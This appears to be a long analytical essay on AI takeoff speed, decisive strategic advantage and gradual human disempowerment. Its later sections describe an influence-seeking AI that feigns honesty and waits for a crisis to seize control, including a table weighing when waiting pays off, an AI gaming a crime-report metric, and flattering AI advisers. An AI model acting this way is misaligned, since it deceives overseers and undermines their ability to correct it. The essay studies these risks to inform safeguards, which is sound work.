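The dispute over sudden or gradual takeoff needs a definition of a jump, because anyone can find a steep part in some curve. The research project AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier pace happen at once. It found ten events in the history of technology that each brought more than a century of progress, including the first atomic bombs and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. Such jumps are therefore possible, but rare among the thousands of inventions that might have produced one.

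The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so a model that scored 15 points above the previous best would make a year's progress in one step. Under the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use, this would be equivalent to training with about ten times as much computing power. Human control depends on whether a single step uses up all the room for growth that remains after a warning.

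### What the record shows so far

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. The trend steepened without a sudden jump in scores, and the pace has been fairly steady since. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. AI wrote a rapidly growing share of the labs' code in those 13 months, but scores did not clearly rise any faster. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical of rapid self-improvement and reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

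METR's time horizon is harder to interpret. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, compared with about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. In March it corrected its method, which cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Later estimates of the doubling time from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project are all close to four months.

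METR then ran out of sufficiently long tasks. It considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current set, and reports only that Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of "at least 16 hours". Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February. At one doubling every four months, the best model in October would have a horizon of about 48 hours. METR's tasks could hardly distinguish that from a leap to 500 hours, so the measure no longer works in the range where the two sides' predictions differ.

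Some single tests do look like leaps. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score went from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, although Epoch corrected the problems in between. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can all solve, went from almost nothing to most of the marks in under six months:

| Date in 2026 | Best score | As odds of success |
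|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5% | 1 to 199 |
| 24 July | 30.2% | 1 to 2.3 |
| 3 September | 62.7% | 1.7 to 1 |

The right-hand column is based on reading the score as a chance of success, which is only roughly correct. On that reading, the odds about tripled every month, both from March to July and from July to September. The score seems to leap because, when odds grow steadily, a percentage rises slowly near zero, quickly through the middle and slowly again near 100. Three points from different models can't establish a trend, but they fit steady and very fast progress at least as well as a sudden jump. Christiano's slightly worse version also existed, since Claude Opus 5 got about half of Astra's score six weeks earlier.

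One change on this test was abrupt. On 3 September, the same model scored 99.9 percent when ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, let it use OpenAI software that manages what the model keeps in view. This shows that the software around a model can suddenly make a large difference without any new training, at least on one kind of puzzle. It is some evidence for thresholds, and it means that a chart that compares only models may miss a jump.

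Overall, the record fits Christiano's view better. But it comes from a period when people still did much of the research, and Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens after that.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to dominate the world. A project could have this advantage and not use it, or try to use it and fail through bad luck.

The most common example is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. A commenter in Grace's reading group suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it replenished its small stock of bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so the loss of a few cities might only have led it to overrun the rest of Europe. Even a four-year lead in the most destructive weapon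 ever built may not have been decisive. A third commenter added that people would rarely risk destruction for an even chance of ruling the world, but an AI with other aims might.

Bostrom thought the speed of takeoff largely determines whether one project gets such an advantage. Rivals in technology are often months or a few years apart. For example, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed about four months later. If takeoff lasts a week, the first project will probably finish before the second starts, whereas several projects will go through a ten-year takeoff together.

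### Kokotajlo's case for a slow route to dominance

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff has at least a 30 percent chance of giving one AI project a decisive advantage. He claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 would have had roughly ten-to-one odds in a war against the entire world of 1910. If AI makes history go 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was before.

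The example of Germany is doubtful. An army moved back to 1910 would soon run short of fuel and spare parts that nobody yet made in quantity. A lead in weapons also needs an economy to support it, which a single company doesn't have.

Kokotajlo then explains how a project could get so far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. The leader can use everyone else's public inventions as well as a growing stock of its own that it keeps secret. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology secret, but he thinks secrets leak much more easily from an entire economy than from one company. Spies and disgruntled employees also won't become 10 to 100 times as active just because research speeds up that much. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

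A company that hoards its inventions gives up income it could spend on more research. Kokotajlo replied that investors will fund a project through years of losses, as Google's parent company did for DeepMind. This argument is less convincing if AI is making the whole economy boom, because rivals that sell their technology would be growing as fast as the economy. The leader could still sell access to its AI without revealing how it works, as AI companies mostly do.

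In his scenario, the leader starts one year ahead, and leaks cut the lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as in the industrial era, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast for the lead to equal the crucial 30 years.

### The mistake he found

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo restated the argument more carefully and then rejected it. In the improved version, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years is probably decisive in a takeoff of this kind, leads of this length are fairly common in technology, and the leader has a reasonable chance of keeping one for a few years. He still accepted the first two claims, but in making the third he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

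Suppose a rival gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 100 secret ideas, so the leader is one year ahead. Then research everywhere speeds up tenfold. Both now gain 1,000 public ideas a year, and the leader also adds 100 secret ones. After a year the leader has 200 secret ideas, twice as many as before, but its lead has shrunk from a year to about ten weeks because the rival can now gain 200 ideas in that time.

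Kokotajlo compares the projects to two cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the time gap shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

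Much of the argument survives the correction. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, none can benefit from the others' work, so the leader stays ahead by the same amount of time, and that lead becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo also guesses that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. Christiano agreed that a major nation could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, but he didn't expect a company to do it. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could capture one by lobbying and persuasion.

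So who gets ahead depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own internal work. Today, published research, shared suppliers and people changing jobs help all labs. Once AI does most of a lab's research, more of the acceleration comes from a system that rivals can't use. Seventeen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems that are best at AI research to themselves. If self-improvement is strong enough, the argument that Kokotajlo withdrew may therefore hold again.

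### What a lead is worth

If capability doubles at a constant rate, a lead of a given length makes the leader 2^(lead / doubling time) times as capable as the follower:

| Lead | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.05 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 4 months | 1.1 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 8 | 4,096 |

A one-year lead hardly mattered at the pace of Moore's law, but at the recent pace of METR's time horizon, it means the leader's AI can complete tasks eight times as long. That doesn't make the leader eight times as powerful, because the same AI may be decisive in finding security flaws and make no difference to who controls a port.

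Current leads are among the shortest in the table. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 finding by Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. Models that reached first place on Epoch's index stayed there for a median of seven weeks. When a model lost first place to a newer one from the same company, the company's lead over rivals lasted longer than the model's stay. These figures cover only models that outsiders can test, and a lab may have a better one in-house.

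A short lead could become a large gap in capability if labs speed up one after another. Suppose two labs are four months apart, capability doubles every four months, and research at each lab becomes ten times as fast once its AI reaches a certain level. The leader makes 40 months of ordinary progress in the four months between reaching that level and its rival reaching it. By then the leader's AI is about a thousand times as capable as the rival's by this measure, up from twice as capable. The rival is still four months behind, so if capability has a ceiling, the rival catches up about four months after the leader reaches it.

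The leader would therefore have a few months to turn a huge advantage in capability into a lasting one in power. That time might be enough to disable rivals' computers or win over a government, but it wouldn't be enough to build an army or a chip factory unless the AI had found much faster ways to do so.

### The warning of September 2026

Chan and colleagues' paper came out on 28 September 2026 through the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. Its more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), they wrote in a personal capacity.

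The paper describes recent progress as rapid but largely steady, and warns that this could change. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. With full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would make this workforce a hundred times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. This wouldn't require a Yudkowsky-style leap, since each system could be only somewhat better than the one before.

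Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. In their example, a state gains a decisive advantage in cyberspace from a small lead in military research. They add that rivals who see this coming might attack first, but they don't calculate how large the initial lead would have to be. Kokotajlo's correction suggests that it could be small if the state's own AI drove the acceleration, but would have to be much larger if the acceleration came from research that everyone shared.

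The paper also mentions reasons why checks on power might hold. Capabilities could spread to other countries and companies, and some capabilities might help defenders more than attackers. AI might also surpass people in fields like mathematics and hacking long before it surpasses them in general, which would give everyone more time. The paper is politically important because of who wrote it, but it adds no new measurements. Its case for an intelligence explosion relies on the same studies of research returns and experiments that leave the strength of today's loop uncertain.

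### Forecasts

Predictions about takeoff vary widely, partly because forecasters answer different questions. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the moment when AI can do all AI research. They estimate a 60 percent chance that the resulting explosion would fit more than three years of recent progress into one year. In their model, the result depends on how much automation speeds up research at first, how quickly returns diminish, and how far software is from its limits.

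In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI outperforms the best human programmers in early 2027 and all humans at every task around the end of that year. The leading company is only months ahead of its rivals throughout. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by the middle of 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as AI that is better than nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. If it arrives by 2100, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that the median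 expert substantially underestimates progress.

These forecasts contradict each other less than the dates suggest. The institute asks when AI will have mastered the last and hardest occupation, while *AI 2027* is mostly about how quickly AI progresses after it has mastered AI research. Someone could expect general intelligence in 2050 and still expect the final stage to take a year. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on an expert workshop, calls automated AI research a potential source of major strategic surprise, though the participants disagreed about how likely that is.

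### What each side infers about danger

Yudkowsky infers that a sudden takeoff would give people only one chance to get the AI's aims right, because nobody could correct the first AI to pull ahead. This follows if the AI goes from harmless to uncorrectable in a single step. Speed alone doesn't imply that its aims would be bad, or that its abilities could grow enough for it to win. Smooth growth isn't necessarily safe either, since it can still be too fast for people to respond in time.

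Hanson argues that shared growth makes the values of any single AI matter less, because law, trade and competition would restrain AIs much as they restrain people. Shared growth makes it harder for one project to dominate, but law and trade protect those who have something to offer or the means to enforce their rights. People might lose both, even if no single AI is in the lead. Christiano doesn't consider a gradual takeoff safe either, and expects it to transform the world sooner than a sudden one would.

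Another weakness in the inference from short leads to safety is that a leader can use its lead to be careful as well as to gain power. A lab that is seven weeks ahead can stop for about seven weeks before a rival passes it, and Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks would use up nearly all of that time. If the leading lab found a serious flaw that took a year to fix, it would have to persuade its rivals to wait or fix the flaw while someone else took the lead.

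## How an AI that grows slowly could still gain the upper hand

Kokotajlo's argument depends on one AI project pulling ahead of the others. People could also lose control while every project improves slowly and none has much of a lead. Correcting AI might gradually come to require people to give up too much, even if it never improves too fast for them to respond in principle.

Slow growth gives people time, but the time helps only if they notice what is happening, agree on what to do, and do it before it becomes too difficult. The earlier comparison of doubling time with response time assumes that they start responding at the first warning.

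People can hand decisions to an AI without losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence with no realistic way to get it back. A patient under general anaesthetic has no influence over her operation, but she chose the surgeon and will wake up in a few hours. A society in which AI does nearly all the work could likewise remain in control if people could still change the AI's goals or take the work back. The slow routes are dangerous because they make it harder to take the work back.

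### A growing share of activity

Suppose AI runs 1 percent of the world's economic activity, and this part grows faster than the rest. The ratio of AI-run to human-run activity starts at 1 to 99. If the two growth rates differ by g and both parts grow continuously, then after t years

ratio = (1/99) × e^(g × t)

AI runs half of everything when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln(99)/g, or about 4.6/g years.

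| Difference in growth rates | From 1% to 10% | From 1% to 50% | From 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points a year | 48 years | 92 years | 136 years |
| 20 percentage points a year | 12 years | 23 years | 34 years |
| 50 percentage points a year | 5 years | 9 years | 14 years |

The growth rates in this table stay constant, and the AI doesn't have to get any cleverer. With a difference of 5 points, AI's share rises only from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent in the first ten years, so few people would worry. They could also be getting richer throughout. If the human-run part grows by 2 percent a year, it is about six times as large as at the start when AI overtakes it. The process doesn't cause a fall in living standards, which would be an obvious warning.

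The process stops if the difference in growth rates disappears. AI-run businesses might run short of electricity or customers, and very fast growth rarely lasts once a sector is large. A government could also tax AI-run businesses until they grew no faster than other businesses. That seems feasible for a difference of 5 percentage points, but much harder for one of 50.

AI can do a large share of the work without being in control. Machines spin practically all the world's yarn but don't control the textile industry. By Anthropic's count, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development, but the staff can still switch it off. The share starts to matter for control when AI also decides how to use the proceeds and the owners can't judge those decisions. An owner who can dismiss an AI manager when profits fall still has some control, but she has much less if she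 has to rely on the manager to tell her whether the profits are real.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said this could end with people unable to take back the work they had delegated to something like 100 billion AI workers, or about twelve for every living person. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop them if they tried.

### Handovers that are hard to reverse

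People can become dependent on AI long before it runs half the economy. Suppose a water company lets an AI schedule its repairs, then control the pressure in the pipes, then choose the suppliers. Each change saves money and works well. Every year, a fifth of the employees who can do these jobs leave or forget how. About a third still have the skills after five years, and about a tenth after ten. The company could have reversed the first handover within a week. Ten years later, although nobody ever decided to make the change permanent, the company would have to train a new workforce with hardly anyone to teach it, while the town still needed water every day.

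People may even lose the skills before AI takes over the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that firms and workers have little reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace. If they don't invest, fewer people can do the work, which makes replacement more likely.

Choices about technology also get harder to change as other things come to depend on them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) uses the example of British railway companies, which built tracks of different widths until Parliament set a standard in 1846, to show that a political decision can steer a technology. The example also shows why timing matters, because changing the width of every track in Britain today would be extremely expensive.

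Depending on something doesn't necessarily mean losing control of it, though. Everyone depends on the electricity grid, but an AI, unlike the grid, could choose whom to favour and argue against its own replacement. People can also limit their dependence on an AI by practising how to manage without it. Airline pilots regularly rehearse emergencies in simulators, and hospitals hold drills for computer failures. But practice costs money, and a company that skips it can undercut one that doesn't, so regulators would probably have to require it.

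### Getting what people can measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow loss of control that doesn't require any AI to seek power. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter or reducing reported crimes, but badly for goals that are hard to measure, such as helping the voter decide what is true or making a city safer in ways that nobody records. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects AI to widen the gap between how well people achieve the two kinds of goal.

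For example, suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and the victims report 800 of them. The city asks an AI to reduce the number of reports. Better patrols would prevent a tenth of the burglaries, so there would be 80 fewer reports. A longer reporting form that made half of those 800 victims give up would mean 400 fewer reports. An AI that tries both and keeps whatever works better will choose the form, although nobody asked it to hide crimes.

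The city could catch this by asking a sample of residents whether they had been burgled. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while. As society gets more complex, however, people will need AI to design and check the repairs, and that AI will also pursue something measurable. Eventually, investors might own very profitable companies and have advisers who only make them feel influential. People would really be getting richer for some time, and they might never all agree that something had gone wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind the others.

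This route works only if measures drift away from what people want faster than people can fix them. That is less likely where people can see the results themselves. A resident knows whether someone has burgled her house, but she can't tell whether a new pension law will serve her well in thirty years, so a bad measure of pension laws could last much longer than a bad measure of burglary.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) found a small gap of this kind in real use. It used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Some users asked for complete romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and apparently sent them almost unchanged. A few users who had sent AI-written messages later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The most common severe problem, a potential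 to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that trained its AI only to get good ratings might therefore make the problem worse. The share of such conversations seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues caution that this may be because different people were giving feedback.

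One in a thousand is a low rate, but if 800 million people each had one conversation a week, it would still mean 800,000 conversations a week. The bigger limitation is that researchers can learn little from a single conversation about whether people are losing influence over companies or governments. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which shares two of the paper's four authors, is about that larger loss.

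### The economy, the state and culture

Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any single act of takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems serve people both because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people.

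In the United States, about 60 percent of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. If AI does the work, most people will no longer get their share of output through wages. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose to companies that don't. If two firms start out the same size and oversight slows one firm's growth by 3 percentage points a year, that firm's share of their combined business falls from half to a quarter in 37 years. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before AI can do everything, so workers might have little reason to complain until late.

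Disempowerment can be relative, where people stay prosperous but direct a shrinking part of the economy, or absolute, where they can't meet their basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could happen if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents this as a flowchart, in which widespread use of AI displaces workers until they can't afford to survive. None of these steps is automatic. For example, a state that taxed AI profits could pay everyone enough to live on.

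That solution depends on the state continuing to care about its citizens. States have needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, and soldiers and officials can refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue are the closest existing case of a government that doesn't need its citizens' work. *Position* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty for this reason. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens are fairly well off but have little say in how the country is run, so those two countries better illustrate relative disempowerment. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, presumably because it was one long before it found any. This supports the paper's main recommendation to pass taxes on AI use while governments still need their citizens.

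Very destructive ideas have tended to die out with the communities that held them, because ideas needed people to spread them. AI could remove this safeguard by spreading ideas without people. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example that has so far done little harm: Sydney, an erratic personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and users can easily get even some models from other companies to imitate it.

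*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and treats culture as the start of the whole process, because people get from it the values they use to govern everything else. It presents social media recommendation algorithms as proof that AI has already radicalised politics and changed election results, but the evidence is weaker than that. In large experiments around the 2020 US election, replacing users' algorithmic Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones for three months hardly changed their political attitudes.

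Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence the economy, the state and culture have on one another can spread problems as easily as it can repair them. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both laws and public opinion. A repair can also move the problem elsewhere. If people live on state payments because they no longer earn wages, the state gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes.

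The problems could plausibly reinforce each other in this way, but nobody has measured how strongly they do. As with the self-improvement loop, a disturbance could grow with each cycle or die away. Jedlička criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for considering only the feedback that makes things worse. He expects people to resist, as the Luddites did by breaking textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did by demanding rules on AI in 2023.

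He admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had more success, but they had leverage because the studios still needed them. A strike by people whose work AI can do just as well would achieve little, so resistance is more likely to succeed early. Resistance would also face opposition from other people. Jedlička thinks those whose jobs depend on AI companies could become a powerful bloc that defends the technology, even if no AI wanted power.

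Countries may also adopt AI at different speeds, which could leave people with more influence in some than in others. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's labour protections might soften the shock there. But if two economies start at the same size and one grows 5 percentage points a year more slowly, it will be less than a quarter as large as the other after thirty years. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would then have the least influence in the most powerful economies.

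### Waiting for a better chance

The other half of *What failure looks like* is about AI systems that do want influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wants influence has a good reason to perform well, because more people will then rely on it. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, such a system will try to seem honest.

Christiano doesn't know how common influence-seeking systems would be. Many flaws in an AI's aims could lead it to seek influence, because influence is useful for a wide variety of goals. But training changes a system gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right aims before it is sophisticated enough to pretend to have them.

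An influence-seeking system could be useful for years, earning money for its owners and giving good advice. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might make many automated systems fail at once, when people could no longer recover without them. The system would then no longer benefit from cooperating, and it could try to keep whatever influence it had. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that nothing happens.

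Whether such a system would wait depends on what it risks by waiting. Suppose its chance of winning is 5 percent now and doubles every year, and each year there is some chance that it loses the opportunity altogether. The last two columns give its overall chance of success if it plans to wait that long:

| Years of waiting | Chance of winning when it tries | Overall, if it has a 60% chance of lasting each year | Overall, if it has a 40% chance |
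|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| 2 | 20% | 7% | 3% |
| 3 | 40% | 9% | 3% |
| 4 | 80% | 10% | 2% |

In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the system has a better than even chance of lasting each year. It could lose its opportunity because its developer replaces it with a successor that has different aims, because a rival AI acts first, or because researchers discover its aims. Developers now release a new leading model every few months, so four years is a long time to wait. But if its successors have the same aims, the system loses nothing by being replaced and can leave the attempt to them, so a flaw that passes from one generation to the next makes waiting much more attractive. If the system gains enough from cooperating, it may never make the attempt, which is what Barnett hopes for.

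People can make waiting riskier for an AI system by replacing models often, training them in different ways and looking hard for hidden aims. In the table, this would lead the system to try immediately, when its chance of success is 5 percent, instead of waiting four years for a 10 percent chance. A failed early attempt would also give people a clear warning, although it could still do a lot of damage.

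The agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't waiting for a better moment. That is mildly reassuring about those agents, but a system that was waiting successfully wouldn't have left evidence like a break-in. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one before the failure they can't recover from. They should still fix the small ones, but several years without a serious incident wouldn't prove that the remaining systems are safe.

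### Owners and advisers

People own practically all capital, and they write the laws. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this should protect at least some of them. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do, competition between easily copied workers should push their pay down to about what it costs to run them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50 percent. People could therefore own all of an economy in which AI does 99 percent of the work, and AI's growing share of that work would not be evidence of who was in charge.

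Ownership is worth less if the owners can't tell what their property is doing, as with Christiano's investors. Taxes may also be easy to avoid, because an AI-run company could record the AI's own projects as business expenses. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its strong starting position. But the aristocrats mostly stayed rich, and they lost power to other people. Their case shows that owners can lose relative influence, but it is poor evidence that humanity as a whole could.

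The essay accepts that most people, who own little, might lose nearly all their influence. It expects power to end up with a small group of owners, executives and officials. For people outside that group, this might differ little from rule by AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a single measure of human influence does not show how that influence is divided among people. But if the essay is right, a few people would have gained the upper hand by using AI as a tool.

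Those few people could also get good advice. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, if developers learn to build AI that is truthful and serves its user, the leaders of the main countries and companies can ask it whether they are losing control. There are only dozens of them, so they should be able to agree to stop. Personal judgements of the risk differ widely. The essay's guess is that a future in which well-aligned AI still disempowers everyone is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50 percent chance that people gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction.

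Good advice doesn't guarantee agreement. Governments have had authoritative scientific reports on climate change since 1990, yet global carbon dioxide emissions have since risen by more than half. A leader might also knowingly accept a bargain in which AI keeps her rich and powerful for the rest of her life and takes over afterwards.

People may not choose truthful advisers, and the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied are a small reason to worry about this. The essay describes such a scenario, in which around 20 leading AI companies sell increasingly flattering systems. People who want honest warnings become a shrinking minority, partly because they are less keen to put AI to work and so control less and less of the economy. The essay describes this version as more convincing than its author had expected.

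### Rival AIs

Competition between AI systems might protect people even if they can't judge the systems themselves. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson replies to Christiano by comparing people to an employer whose agents know more than she does, a problem that economists have studied for decades. A later reply to Hanson, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, quotes his example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a kingdom. Hanson suspects that the child is better off with more capable agents.

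Capable regents have both overthrown and protected young kings. Edward V became king of England in 1483, at the age of twelve. His protector, his very capable uncle Richard, took the throne within three months. Henry III became king at nine, in the middle of a civil war. His equally capable regent, William Marshal, won the war for him, and Henry reigned for 56 years. An agent's ability seems to matter less than his loyalty and whether anyone else can stop him. Economists also usually assume in their models that the employer can enforce a contract, but people might lose the ability to enforce one on an AI.

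Rival AI systems could make it harder for one of them to wait for its chance to seize power, since the others would have reasons to expose it. Rivals would do much less to prevent the other slow routes, because competition pushes companies to remove human oversight and states to automate their armies. More rivals could therefore make people dependent on AI sooner.

### Dealing with problems as they appear

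*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, because the process is slow and people will understand it better and have more capable AI to help them once it has begun. The essay also predicts that millions of AI researchers will make AI's aims either much better or so bad that the danger is no longer gradual.

Past technologies partly support this. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans could damage the ozone layer. Other scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to limit the gases. The response to leaded petrol was much slower. Doctors warned about it in the 1920s, but drivers could still buy it in one country until 2021.

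But in both cases, governments were as able to act at the end as at the beginning. The chemicals didn't replace the officials who had to regulate them, and manufacturers could switch to substitutes. With AI, people may lose what they need to respond while they delay, such as the skills to do the work themselves, the bargaining power of workers, and the state's reliance on ordinary taxpayers. Research into the later stages can probably wait, but people would have to protect these things early because they are hard to rebuild.

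Early action also requires measurement. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws, which is a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. They also recommend compulsory human oversight for critical decisions and higher taxes on AI revenue. However, they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it.

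Most of these measurements track how much work AI does. Testing whether people can still take that work back would measure control more directly. A hospital could run one ward without AI for a week each year and record what went wrong. If the ward managed the full week one year but only a day four years later, the hospital would know it was losing the ability to correct its AI, even if the AI had never made a serious mistake.
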